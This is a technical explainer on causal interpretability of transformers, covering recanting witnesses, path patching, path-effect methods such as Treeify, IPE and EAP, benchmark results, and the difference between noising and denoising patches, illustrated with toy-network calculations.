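A recanting witness can first occur when a model has a second attention layer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a two-layer model with eight heads in each layer and no MLPs. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can predict "athan" by induction, which means finding the earlier "N" and copying what came after it. In their model, head 0.0 marks each position with the token before it. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 then attend to a position marked as following an "N" and copy the token there. To isolate the path from the input through 0.0 and 1.5 to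 the output, we would have to send head 0.0's clean value to 1.5, but its corrupted value to the output and the other seven second-layer heads. Head 0.0 is therefore a recanting witness. A second-layer head can't be one, because its value goes only to the output.

In a transformer with MLPs, a single layer is enough to produce a recanting witness. The attention heads feed both the MLP in their own layer and the output, so they become recanting witnesses if we include the path through the MLP and exclude the direct one. The toy network is a one-layer transformer of this kind, with f0 as the attention layer and f1 as the MLP. Some models, such as the Pythia family, instead run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input. One such layer has no recanting witness, since neither part receives the other's output, but adding a second layer brings the problem back.

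In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a small model with two full layers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They drew the model as a graph, with separate query, key and value inputs for each attention layer. The first attention layer has six readers in this graph: both MLPs, the three inputs of the second attention layer, and the output. The first MLP has five.

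To find which edges mattered, researchers replaced the vector on one edge at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. When the model had learned to predict by induction, the second attention layer got its queries, keys and values mainly through the first MLP. An induction head doesn't need an MLP, so a researcher who assumed the standard circuit would have picked the wrong edges. The first MLP would also be a recanting witness for any claim about the keys alone, because it supplies the queries and values too.

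The number of possible conflicts grows quickly with depth. A first-layer head in GPT-2 small has 145 outgoing edges: one to the MLP in its own layer, 143 to the heads and MLPs in later layers, and one to the output. Including one of these edges while excluding another that leads to the output makes the head a recanting witness.

### Queries, keys, values and token positions

Splitting each head's input into query, key and value gives earlier components more readers. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' model, head 0.0 goes from nine readers to 25, and it can now be a recanting witness within a single later head. Their initial hypothesis about induction was that the keys of heads 1.5 and 1.6 depend on head 0.0, while their queries and values come straight from the tokens. Testing this requires passing head 0.0's real output to the keys and a replacement to the queries and values of the same two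 heads.

In a model like GPT-2, a query, key or value vector cannot be a recanting witness, because only its own head uses it. In models such as Llama 3, several heads share the same keys and values, so a shared key could be a recanting witness if we included the path through one of those heads and excluded the path through another.

A witness is less of a problem for paths through the values. If we hold the attention patterns fixed, an attention-only model is linear in its input tokens, and the impossibility result does not apply to linear models. This exception doesn't cover paths through the queries and keys, because they determine the attention patterns through a softmax, which is nonlinear.

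Treating each token position separately removes some witnesses. The next-token prediction depends directly only on the last position in the final layer, so a component's output at an earlier position can affect the prediction only if a later head attends to that position. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) makes the related point that to cut a transformer's input off from its output, we need the residual stream at every position in a middle layer, but only at the last position in the final layer.

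In the induction example, the relevant output of head 0.0 is at the first "athan", well before the end of the prompt. That output has no direct edge to the prediction, so the path through the induction head no longer conflicts with the direct path. It feeds only the keys and values of the eight second-layer heads at that position, which leaves 16 outgoing edges instead of 25. Head 0.0 is still a recanting witness if we choose the key edges and exclude the value edges.

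Distinguishing between positions also allows finer claims. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that their hypothesis about the values accounted for only 64.1 per cent of what the two induction heads contributed, as measured by the model's loss (its prediction error). They then added eight paths by letting the first-layer heads feed the values too, provided that the information came from the same position, and the figure rose to 86.2 per cent. The induction heads were using information from the routes first excluded, so a conflict at the first-layer heads can involve two routes that both matter.

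### Two drawings of the same model

So far the nodes have been components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead make the successive states of the residual stream into nodes as well:

zₗ = xₗ₋₁ + (the sum of the heads in layer l, applied to xₗ₋₁)

xₗ = zₗ + MLPₗ(zₗ)

A component in this drawing has only one outgoing edge, which leads to the next sum, so it can never be a recanting witness. The recanting witnesses are the states, because each one feeds both the next components and the skip connection around them. In the toy network, the state A = f0(x) + x feeds both f1 and the output.

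| Chosen paths | Witness with components as nodes | Witness with stream states as nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything through f0 | None | None |
| x → f0 → f1 → output | f0 | A |
| x → f1 → output | None | A |
| Everything through f1 | f0 | A |
| Everything except x → f0 → f1 → output | f0 | No choice of edges selects these paths |

The quantity in the third row, f1(f0(x′) + x) + f0(x′) + x′, is identifiable in the first drawing but not in the second. The theorem allows any variable to have an unknown rule and its own noise, and the second drawing treats A as such a variable. But A is an exact sum, so the first drawing can give f0(x) and x separate edges into f1. Some quantities that are unidentifiable under the theorem can therefore be recovered if we know that the residual stream only adds.

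The last row is Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' running example, the hypothesis that f1 does not use f0's output. When nodes represent states, no choice of edges can express this hypothesis, because the edge from A to f1 carries f0(x) and x together. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of paths correspond to a choice of edges in that drawing.

In a larger model, a single recanting witness in the graph with states as nodes can become many in the graph with components as nodes. Suppose we want to isolate all paths through head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the Name Movers. With states as nodes, the residual stream entering layer 9 is a recanting witness, because head 9.9 must receive its clean value and the skip connection must receive its corrupted value. With components as nodes, the potential witnesses are the 117 heads and MLPs in the nine earlier layers, each of which can feed both head 9.9 and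 something after it.

### Does every component have a witness?

Head 9.9 illustrates Vaidyanathan and colleagues' argument. To isolate a component, we have to block its bypass (the skip connection and, for a head, the other heads in its layer). The state entering the layer must then have one value for the component and another for the bypass. The same conflict arises if we isolate the bypass and block the component.

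But the argument only works if that state is different from the treatment, and in the first layer they are the same. For a first-layer head, the blocked skip connection is an edge leaving the input. The other heads in the layer have no open outgoing edges, so R1 moves their blocks back to the edges from the input. All the blocks are then on edges leaving the treatment, so there is no witness, however many layers follow.

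In GPT-2 small, the claim holds for all heads and MLPs except the 12 first-layer heads, which leaves 144 components. The first MLP is among them because it reads the heads in its own layer, though in Pythia it would be exempt. Of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, only the Duplicate Token heads 0.1 and 0.10 are exempt. The third Duplicate Token head, 3.0, does a similar job but takes input from three layers of earlier components, any of which may be a recanting witness. "Guarantees" is therefore too strong, but a researcher who picks a component from the middle of a model should expect a recanting witness.

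The claim also concerns one particular question, the effect of everything that passes through a single component. For path claims more generally, several structures escape:

- If we choose all of a component's outgoing edges together, it needs only one value and cannot recant. Components before it still can, as f0 does when we choose everything through f1.
- A component with one reader cannot recant. The last MLP in a transformer is an example, since only the output reads it.
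- If R1 and R2 can move every block back to an edge leaving the input, there is no witness. This covers the effect of everything that passes through a first-layer head, all paths in a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, and x → f1 → output in the toy network.
- A component's output at a position that nothing later reads has no path to the prediction. This is true of every position except the last in a model's final layer. Positions before the first difference between the two prompts are also safe, because their values are the same in both runs.
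- If a component writes to a subspace (a set of directions in the residual stream) that only one later component reads, its other edges carry nothing. We can delete them, which leaves it with one reader.
- The whole residual stream at one depth, across all positions, has no bypass. Everything passes through it, so there is nothing to exclude.

Exact separation into subspaces is easiest to find in artificial models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe Tracr, a tool that compiles programs into transformer weights. Tracr stores each variable in its own subspace, and each operation reads only the variables that the program gives it. We can then justify deleting an edge by how the model was built, without relying on an experiment that found no effect.

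Trained models could do something similar. Elhage and colleagues note that a head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger stream, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and not interact. But they expect the stream's dimensions to be in heavy demand. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so many variables probably have to share directions. Layer normalisation also weakly connects even separate subspaces. In an ordinary language model, then, a missing edge is usually only approximately missing, and a small measured effect does not show that the edge is absent on other prompts.

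### Changing the treatment

Another way to avoid the recanting witness is to start the path later. If we take f0's output as the treatment and choose its two values ourselves, f0 is no longer a witness, and sending one value to f1 and the other to the output is an edge intervention. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, arrange interventions in three levels. Node interventions are a special case of edge interventions, which are a special case of path interventions. In models where each variable has its own independent noise, data on the variables identify the result of any edge intervention, but not the result of a path intervention that we cannot rewrite as an edge intervention. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) gives the recanting witness as the reason path effects can be unidentifiable when the effects of edge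 interventions are identifiable.

In a transformer example, *Beyond Importance* (2026) aims to measure how an early contribution to the residual stream, r₀, affects the output through the late attention and MLP layers. r₀ can also reach the output directly along the stream. If the treatment is the prompt, r₀ is a recanting witness, because it must take its new value on the path through the late layers and its old value on the direct path. If the treatment is r₀ itself, and the late layers and the output are the only other nodes, we need only block the edge from r₀ to the output. That edge starts at the treatment, so there is no recanting witness.

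An experiment that starts from r₀ or f0 supports a narrower claim, because it shows what happens when that component's output changes but not how much of the prompt's influence reaches the component. To claim that information about the prompt travels along the whole path, we have to make the prompt the treatment again, which brings back the recanting witness problem.

### What a witness does not rule out

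A recanting witness limits what we can infer from certain data, but it does not make the path effect undefined. Orujlu and colleagues illustrate this with two small models, which compute x(y + z) and xy + xz. Someone who can only set x, y and z and see the result cannot distinguish them. Suppose x = 2 and y = z = 1, and we change x to 3 on one edge only. The first model uses x once, so the result is 3 × 2 = 6. The second uses it twice, so changing one of those uses gives 3 + 2 = 5. Both answers are well defined, but no experiment on the inputs would reveal which one is right. A user who can only send prompts to a language model has the same limitation.

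A researcher with access to the model's internals can compute the path effect for a given pair of prompts. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen say that we generally cannot observe one individual under two conflicting treatments, but they mention logic gates in a digital circuit as a possible exception. A transformer's forward pass is another, because running the model once on each prompt gives us both f0(x) and f0(x′). These are fixed vectors, so the path effect has a single value.

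The problem can come back if researchers keep only averages over many prompts. Suppose a paper reports that a head is active on half of the clean prompts and half of the corrupted ones. The head could be active on both versions of the same prompts, or on exactly one version of every prompt, and the reported averages fit both possibilities. These are the two cases of the coin example, in which the average path effect was 0 or −1/2.

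Averages can mislead even when there is no witness. The guarantee that experiments identify witness-free effects assumes there are no hidden common causes, but a prompt's names and wording affect many components at once, so they act as a hidden common cause across a dataset. Recording both activations for each pair of prompts solves this problem and the one witnesses cause, because the researcher can then compute each pair's effect before averaging.

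## How does path patching compute the effect of a single path?

Researchers can rerun a transformer on two prompts as often as they like, which a doctor cannot do with one patient and two treatments. The weights fix every function in the network, the researcher chooses the prompt, and running the same prompt twice gives the same activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts neural networks with weather, brains and economies because we can measure and set every variable in a network exactly.

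Because we can read and overwrite a transformer's activations, we can compute nested counterfactuals directly. To compute Y(z, M(z*)), for example, we run the model on prompt z with M patched to its value on prompt z*. If a component is a recanting witness, we save its value on both prompts and give each downstream component that reads it the value required on that path. Researchers use the name "path patching" for several such procedures, which differ in how many paths they change at once.

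### One path in the toy network

In the toy network G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x, let f0(x) = 2x and f1(u) = u², with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. On the clean input, f0 outputs 2, f1 receives 2 + 1 = 3 and outputs 9, and the total is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. On the corrupted input, every value is 0.

Suppose we want to corrupt only the path input → f0 → f1 → output. The clean input is now the reference, so every other path keeps its clean value. f1 must receive f0's corrupted output (0) and the clean input (1), while the final sum must still receive f0's clean output (2).

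| Experiment | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | f1(2 + 1) + 2 + 1 | 12 |
| Corrupt only input → f0 → f1 → output | f1(0 + 1) + 2 + 1 | 4 |
| Corrupt only input → f0 → output | f1(2 + 1) + 0 + 1 | 10 |
| Patch f0 everywhere | f1(0 + 1) + 0 + 1 | 2 |

Corrupting only the one path lowers the output from 12 to 4, an effect of −8. Ordinary activation patching lowers it to 2 because it changes both paths through f0. f0 is a recanting witness for the single path, but this doesn't make the calculation any harder.

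### Senders and receivers

Wang and colleagues begin with a sender head and one or more receivers. A receiver is the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream. Their method takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the clean prompt and save every activation.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output set to its corrupted value and every other head's output frozen at its clean value. The MLPs and layer normalisations recompute. Save the value that each receiver would now have.
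4. Run the clean prompt once more with the receivers set to these saved values, and let everything after them recompute.

The effect is the difference in score between the second and fourth runs. Wang and colleagues averaged this difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Freezing the other heads blocks any route that goes from the sender through another head to the receiver, but the change can still pass through MLPs. In the toy network, with f0 as the sender and the final sum as the receiver, the "direct effect" of f0 therefore depends on what kind of component f1 is. If f1 is an MLP, it recomputes and the output falls to 2, an effect of −10. If f1 is another attention head, it stays frozen at 9 and the output falls only to 10, an effect of −2.

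This is a reasonable choice for a study of attention heads because it treats the MLPs as part of the connections between heads. But GPT-2 small cannot do the IOI task without its later MLPs, so a "direct" connection between two heads may include a lot of processing.

The procedure also changes far more than one path from input to output. For example, when the sender is the S-Inhibition head 7.3 and the receiver is the query of the Name Mover head 9.6, the change can pass through or skip each of the MLPs in layers 7 and 8, which gives four routes between the heads. Eight billion routes lead from the prompt to head 7.3, and 1,352 lead from head 9.6 to the output, so the single experiment changes about 43 trillion paths. It is good evidence that head 7.3 influences head 9.6 without going through a third head. It doesn't show where the information in head 7.3 came from, and Wang and colleagues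 needed further experiments to trace that.

Geiger and colleagues define path patching as a type of recursive interchange intervention. An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input. A recursive one sets a variable to the value it would have under another interchange intervention. In path patching, the inner intervention sets the sender to its corrupted value in the third run, and we compute the receiver's resulting value. The outer intervention sets the receiver to that value in the fourth run. In the toy network, with f1 as the receiver, we set f1 to the value it would have on the clean input if f0 had its value from the corrupted input. Longer chains need more levels of nesting.

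The definition does not specify which variables to freeze, and the set can be empty. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) freezes none and calls this "total-effect path patching". Its scores cover every route from one head to another, including those through other heads, and the paper warns that a high score does not establish that the two heads communicate directly. Methods with and without frozen components are both called path patching, so readers need to know which components were frozen to interpret a result.

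A circuit found by path patching may later be evaluated with a less specific test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that the IOI paper specifies its circuit by edges but evaluates it by replacing whole nodes. The circuit's score of 87 per cent is therefore stronger evidence for the choice of heads than for the connections between them.

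### A separate input for every path

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wanted to test any set of complete paths, from the input to the output. Their solution, which they call Treeify, is to copy every shared part of the network until each reader has its own copy. In the toy network, both f1 and the final sum use f0(x) + x, so Treeify makes a copy for each. Each copy uses x twice, so Treeify copies x as well. The result is a tree with four inputs, one for each path:

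G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f1(f0(x₃) + x₂) + f0(x₁) + x₀

If all four inputs are equal, the tree computes the same function as the original network. To corrupt only the path through f0 and f1, we set x₃ to 0 and leave the others at 1. This gives f1(0 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 4, as before. The tree has no recanting witness because it has two copies of f0, each of which takes one value and feeds one node.

A hypothesis in this framework is a list of paths that supposedly matter. The researcher feeds the clean prompt to those paths and a corrupted prompt to all the others. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should not change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the resulting output is exactly Pearl's path-specific quantity for a deterministic network, with the clean prompt as the reference and the supposedly unimportant paths as the chosen ones.

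Path patching uses the same corrupted prompt for all the unimportant paths. Suppose three components compute the same function and a later one averages their outputs. If all three run on one corrupted prompt, the average is a value the network could produce in normal use, whereas three different prompts would give a blend of unrelated values that later components may never have received. Using one prompt also saves computation, because the software can compute f0 on it once and reuse the result wherever f0 appears.

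It also affects which paths count as important. If f0(x) is roughly −x, then the paths input → output and input → f0 → output nearly cancel. Corrupting either path alone changes the output, but corrupting both with the same prompt barely changes it. A researcher can then leave both out of the explanation, but the resulting claim holds only for prompts where they cancel.

### How far the simple story of induction goes

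Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues demonstrated the method mainly on the two-layer model with induction heads 1.5 and 1.6. They used the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web documents and measured how much each hypothesis changed the model's loss on each token. They took the absolute value before averaging so that decreases in loss on some tokens could not cancel out increases on others. A score of 0 per cent means that a hypothesis does as badly as assuming the two heads don't matter, and 100 per cent means that the loss is unchanged on every token.

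The first hypothesis tested was the textbook account, in which only the keys depend on the previous-token head. Its claims about the queries, keys and values explained between 48.7 and 64.1 per cent when tested one at a time, with the heads' other inputs left intact, but 28.2 per cent when tested together.

They then added paths in stages:

| Paths added | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| None (textbook account) | 28.2% |
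| Information from the same token that passes through first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Information from a window of three tokens, for matching longer phrases | 55.2% |
| Direct information about each earlier token, for the keys of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

The last addition came from looking at individual tokens where the hypothesis failed. The restricted model did badly on words such as "Newport" that had appeared earlier in the text, even where no repeated phrase helped predict them. The average unexplained change in loss was 0.777 on uncommon repeated tokens, compared with 0.219 on tokens where induction helps. Head 1.5 also seemed to copy words that are generally likely to recur, which the paper calls parroting. For the head to consistently favor such words, its keys must carry information about the word itself, and the textbook account had excluded the paths that supply this information.

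A hypothesis that includes every path automatically scores 100 per cent, so a rising score means little if paths can be added without limit. The study made only modest additions, each with a mechanism to explain it. Its results are strong evidence that the textbook account does not fully describe these two heads, since that account left nearly three quarters of their contribution unexplained. About a quarter was still unexplained after the additions.

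The result depends on the replacement prompt as much as on the list of paths. In a separate experiment, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model usually continues with a number. When they added noise to the number's input and passed the result through head 5.6, the probability of a number coming next fell from 88.1 to 82.5 per cent. When they used a different number instead of noise, the probability stayed at 88.0 per cent. The head may help the model recognise that there is a number without helping it decide which one should follow. Both calculations are correct, but swapping one number for another tests only whether the head uses the number's value.

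### Passing a change along one chain

Treeify is convenient for reasoning about paths, but we don't need to copy the network to patch only one. *Observable Propagation* (2023) describes one way to avoid the copying. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) introduces another, called Isolating Path Effects, which follows a change from component to component. At each step, it adds the incoming change to the component's clean input, reruns the component, and subtracts the clean output from the new output. The difference becomes the incoming change for the next component.

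For the path through both boxes of the toy network, the steps are:

1. The input changes by 0 − 1 = −1.
2. f0 changes by f0(1 − 1) − f0(1) = −2.
3. f1 changes by f1(3 − 2) − f1(3) = 1 − 9 = −8.
4. The output becomes 12 − 8 = 4.

The change in f0 goes only to f1, and the change in f1 goes only to the output. Every other input keeps its clean value, as it does when we corrupt one input of the tree, so the two methods give the same result for a single path. IPE needs less compute because it reruns only the components on the path. Once the clean activations are available, testing one path takes less than a full run of the model.

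The same procedure can delete a path instead of corrupting it. The initial change is then the negative of the first component's full output, which sets that output to zero along the path. Deletion and corruption have the same effect in the toy network, where the corrupted input is zero, but not in a language model, where removing a name from a path is different from replacing it with another name.

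### Searching a space too large to list

The effect of one path is easy to compute, but GPT-2 small has about 95 quadrillion paths, and each extra layer of the same size multiplies that number by 26. Miller and colleagues left treeified experiments out of their comparison because they often require too much computation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead tested large groups of paths, chosen by inspecting attention patterns. They also tried adding heads one by one, in order of importance, counting all the paths through a head together. On the number prompts, two heads recovered 72.8 per cent of the loss and eight recovered 98.0 per cent. This finds heads efficiently but doesn't separate the paths that run through them.

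Brunello and colleagues search for individual paths, working backwards from the output. They first score each one-edge path that ends at the output by changing everything the path's first component sends along it and measuring the effect. If the score exceeds a threshold, they extend the path one component further back and score the longer path. Otherwise, they drop it and every longer path that would contain it. The search stops when the surviving paths reach the input.

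This rule assumes that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. The stated support is the observation that longer paths usually matter less, but the assumption can fail when contributions cancel. Suppose f0(x) is again close to −x, so that f1 receives almost the same total on every prompt. Corrupting f1 as a whole then has almost no effect, and the search discards it. Yet the paths input → f1 → output and input → f0 → f1 → output might each have a large effect when we corrupt them separately. So a pruned search can't show that the paths it skipped are unimportant, even though it can show that the paths it returns have the computed effects.

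On the IOI task, with a threshold of 0.0001, the search recovered 97.5 per cent of the nodes in the hand-built circuit and 47.6 per cent of its edges. High node recovery is limited evidence of agreement, because lowering the threshold adds nodes of every kind and a search that returned the whole model would recover all of them. Edge recovery is more relevant to claims about routes. The low edge figure may partly reflect how the circuits were compared, since the original paper allowed MLPs to carry a signal between two heads, while IPE treats an MLP as a separate node on the path.

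The computation required rises steeply as the threshold falls, because each further edge adds an exponentially growing number of paths. The paper acknowledges that this makes its current implementation unsuitable for much larger models.

Other methods shrink the problem before searching. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first removes attention heads that seem irrelevant to a task, partly by checking how much each head's input differs between clean and corrupted prompts, and then applies the sender-receiver method to the remaining heads. This reduced the set of heads to search by 56 per cent on average and the running time by 60 to 93 per cent, and the resulting circuits overlapped substantially with those from a full search. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues) starts from a circuit found by another method and extracts linear chains of components from it. In both approaches,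 a head or edge wrongly left out in the first step can't appear in a path later.

### What patching an edge measures instead

Most automated tools score edges rather than whole paths, though the terminology can obscure this. Barez and colleagues, for instance, define path patching as replacing the activation on one edge and measuring the change in the output. This is equivalent to patching a path in the toy network, but usually not in deeper networks.

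To see the difference, add a third box, f2(w) = 3w, to the end of the toy network. Its input w is the old output, and the new output is f2(w) + w. On the clean input, w is 12 and the new output is 36 + 12 = 48. We can now corrupt what f0 sends to f1 in three ways:

| What we corrupt | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The edge f0 → f1 | f2(4) + 4 | 16 |
| Only input → f0 → f1 → output | f2(12) + 4 | 40 |
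| Only input → f0 → f1 → f2 → output | f2(4) + 12 | 24 |

Patching the edge changes f1's output for every component that reads it, so the result combines two paths. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines edge patching this way, with only one component receiving the replacement value but everything that depends on that component recomputing. To isolate a path, we have to intervene again at each later branch. The replacement value also contains every difference between the two prompts that reached f0, by whatever route.

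Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced, applies this test throughout the network. As Barez and colleagues describe it, ACDC moves backwards from the output, patches each edge in turn, and deletes the edge if the score changes by less than a threshold. Each remaining edge made a difference when tested, but a chain of these edges is only a candidate path, as the IOI circuit's position and name signals showed.

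### Estimating edges with gradients

Even edge patching takes a run of the model for each edge, and GPT-2 small has tens of thousands. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the edges at once. A gradient tells us how fast the score changes as we slightly alter an activation. EAP multiplies the gradient at the receiving component by the difference between the sender's corrupted and clean outputs:

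estimated effect of u → v = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the score at v's input)

We get the differences from two forward runs and the gradients from one backward run. The formula would be exact if the score changed linearly as we moved the activation from its original value to its replacement.

In the original toy network, f0's output changes by −2 and the gradient of u² at f1's clean input of 3 is 6, so EAP estimates an effect of −12 for the edge f0 → f1. The true effect is −8, so EAP predicts an output of 0 instead of 4. The error is more serious when the function is flat at the clean input. Li and Subramani note that the estimate is then close to zero however much the activation matters, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives this as a reason for preferring a variant called EAP-IG.

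EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In the toy network, f1's input goes from 0 to 3 as the network's input goes from 0 to 1, so the average gradient is 3. The estimate is then −6, which is closer but still wrong, because moving the whole input also changes what f1 receives directly from it. If we moved only f0's output from 0 to 2, f1's input would go from 1 to 3, the average gradient would be 4, and the estimate would be exactly −8. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists versions of EAP-IG that vary the input and versions that vary internal activations, so readers can't tell from the name alone which average a paper computed.

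Researchers have proposed several other fixes. *EAP-GP* (2025) chooses the points between the two inputs adaptively to avoid regions where the gradients barely respond. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes. In the toy network, a second-order term adds 4 to the original estimate of −12 and makes it exact, but only because f1 is quadratic. The same paper cites earlier work showing that the softmax in attention systematically biases gradient estimates. It also cites a method that learns to correct such errors from a few exact patches.

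Brunello and colleagues ran into these errors when they tried to build paths forwards from the input, using gradients to guess which unfinished paths would be important. The guesses were poor in the early layers, where a wrong choice eliminates the most paths, so they switched to the backward search.

### What the benchmarks compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests methods by the circuits they produce. Arad and colleagues explain its two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits for containing components that help the model give the right answer, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' preference for the right answer departs from the full model's, so zero is best. The results for the IOI task, as Brunello and colleagues report them, are:

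| Method | GPT-2 small, CPR | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CPR | Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG (varying activations) | 1.82 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| IPE, deleting paths | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| IPE, corrupting paths | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

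On GPT-2 small, IPE with corrupted paths comes close to the best methods. On Qwen-2.5, a newer model with more layers, it does only slightly better than chance. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges for a model this size, and a lower threshold might help. This is plausible because the calculation for each path is the same in both models, and Qwen-2.5 just has more paths to search. But they have not yet run the larger search that would confirm it.

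The benchmark also accepts only scores for nodes and edges, so Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths that used it. This loses the information that distinguishes their method, because the same edges can also form paths that the search rejected. The strong result on GPT-2 small shows that path scores can identify useful edges, but it doesn't test whether the individual paths are right.

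A high benchmark score does not mean that a method measures single edges accurately. On Qwen-2.5, the approximate method EAP-IG beats exact edge patching on both measures. The benchmark scores many edges together, and the effects of separate edges need not sum to their joint effect. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes several of these methods, encourages users to check a circuit found by one method against a circuit found by another. A more direct way to check a claim about a particular path is to compute that path's effect exactly. Once any of these methods has suggested a chain of components, computing its exact effect on a given pair of prompts requires rerunning only the components in that chain.

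## Why do two ways of patching the same component give different answers?

A researcher must choose a path before computing its effect, so most studies begin by patching components one at a time to see which ones deserve attention. The result depends on the direction of the patch. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both directions for head 9.9, one of the Name Movers in the IOI circuit, on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Putting the head's clean output into the corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average. Putting its corrupted output into the clean run (noising) lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. Both results are correct because the two patches measure different effects.

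### Four runs of the model

Let x be the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted prompt and M the component. The component and its bypass (the skip connection and, for a head, the other heads in its layer) can each carry clean or corrupted values, so there are four possible runs:

| | Component corrupted | Component clean |
|---|---|---|
| **Bypass corrupted** | Y(x′) | Y(x′, M(x)) |
| **Bypass clean** | Y(x, M(x′)) | Y(x) |

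Here Y(x′, M(x)) is the score when we run the corrupted prompt but set M to its clean output. We recompute everything after M in all four runs.

Denoising compares the two runs in the first row, which gives the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′)

Noising compares the two runs in the second row, which gives the natural indirect effect:

NIE = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′))

The component changes in the same way in both comparisons, but the bypass is corrupted in the first and clean in the second. The interaction is the difference between them:

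INT = NIE − PIE = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)) + Y(x′)

The first column gives the effect of the bypass alone, called the pure direct effect:

PDE = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′)

If we add PDE and NIE, the term Y(x, M(x′)) cancels and leaves Y(x) − Y(x′), the total effect (TE) of changing the prompt. Since NIE is PIE + INT, it follows that

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

INT belongs to the bypass as much as to the component, because subtracting the columns of the table gives the same four terms as subtracting the rows. Noising attributes all of INT to the component, while denoising attributes none of it.

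Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that PIE is the path-specific effect that includes every path through the component and blocks the bypass. They describe NIE as the same quantity combined with an interaction, which is accurate when the corrupted prompt is the reference. But Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. NIE is therefore also a path-specific effect along the same paths, with its sign reversed, for the change from the clean prompt to the corrupted one. INT has the same value whichever prompt is the reference. Preferring PIE to NIE thus amounts to choosing a reference prompt, and there is no mathematical reason to choose one over the other.

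### Three small cases

Suppose the bypass r and the component's output h each go from 0 to 1. The table shows what happens for three possible scores.

| Score | Both 0 | Only h = 1 | Only r = 1 | Both 1 | PIE | PDE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2h + r + 3rh | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| min(r + h, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| rh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

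In the first case, denoising the component restores a third of the total effect, while noising it removes five sixths. The difference comes from the term 3rh, which is nonzero only when both inputs are. In the second case, either input is enough by itself, so noising the component has no effect, and a study that used only noising would miss the component.

The third case is Pearl's drug that works only with aspirin. It cured the patient, but its direct and indirect effects were both zero because the whole benefit came from the interaction between the drug and aspirin.

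The toy network from earlier, with f0(x) = 2x, f1(u) = u² and an input that goes from 0 to 1, also has an interaction. Denoising f0 raises the output from 0 to 2 + 2² = 6, an effect of 6. Noising f0 lowers the output from 12 to 2, an effect of 10. The two effects differ by 4, which is the cross term 2·x·f0(x) that appears when f1 squares x + f0(x).

### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Statisticians disagree about which quantity to call the "natural indirect effect", and the same disagreement appears in work on patching. If the corrupted prompt is the reference, Pearl's natural indirect effect is the denoising effect, PIE. Because most patching studies use noising, Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who uses the name for the quantity that noising measures, NIE. A paper that quotes Pearl's definition, treats the corrupted prompt as the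 reference and then runs a noising experiment has measured a different quantity from the one it defined. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* has clearer names, "pure natural indirect effect" for PIE and "total natural indirect effect" for NIE.

Epidemiologists call INT the mediated interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term formula for it, as one of the four parts into which VanderWeele divides the total effect. His division has an extra part because it also allows the mediator to be held at an arbitrary fixed level. That part is zero when the fixed level is the mediator's own reference value, as it is when the replacement activation comes from the paired corrupted prompt.

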